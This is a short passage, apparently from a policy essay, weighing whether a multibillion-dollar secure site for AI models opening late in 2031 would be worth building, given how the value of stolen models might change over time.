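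A secure site that costs tens of billions of dollars and opens in 2031, three years late, could still be worth building if theft matters because each new model is more valuable than the last. It would protect the most valuable models built up to then. But it may not be worth the money if the first lab to automate its research gains a lead that nobody can close, because the models of 2028 would then matter most, and a state that stole one of them might not need to steal another.
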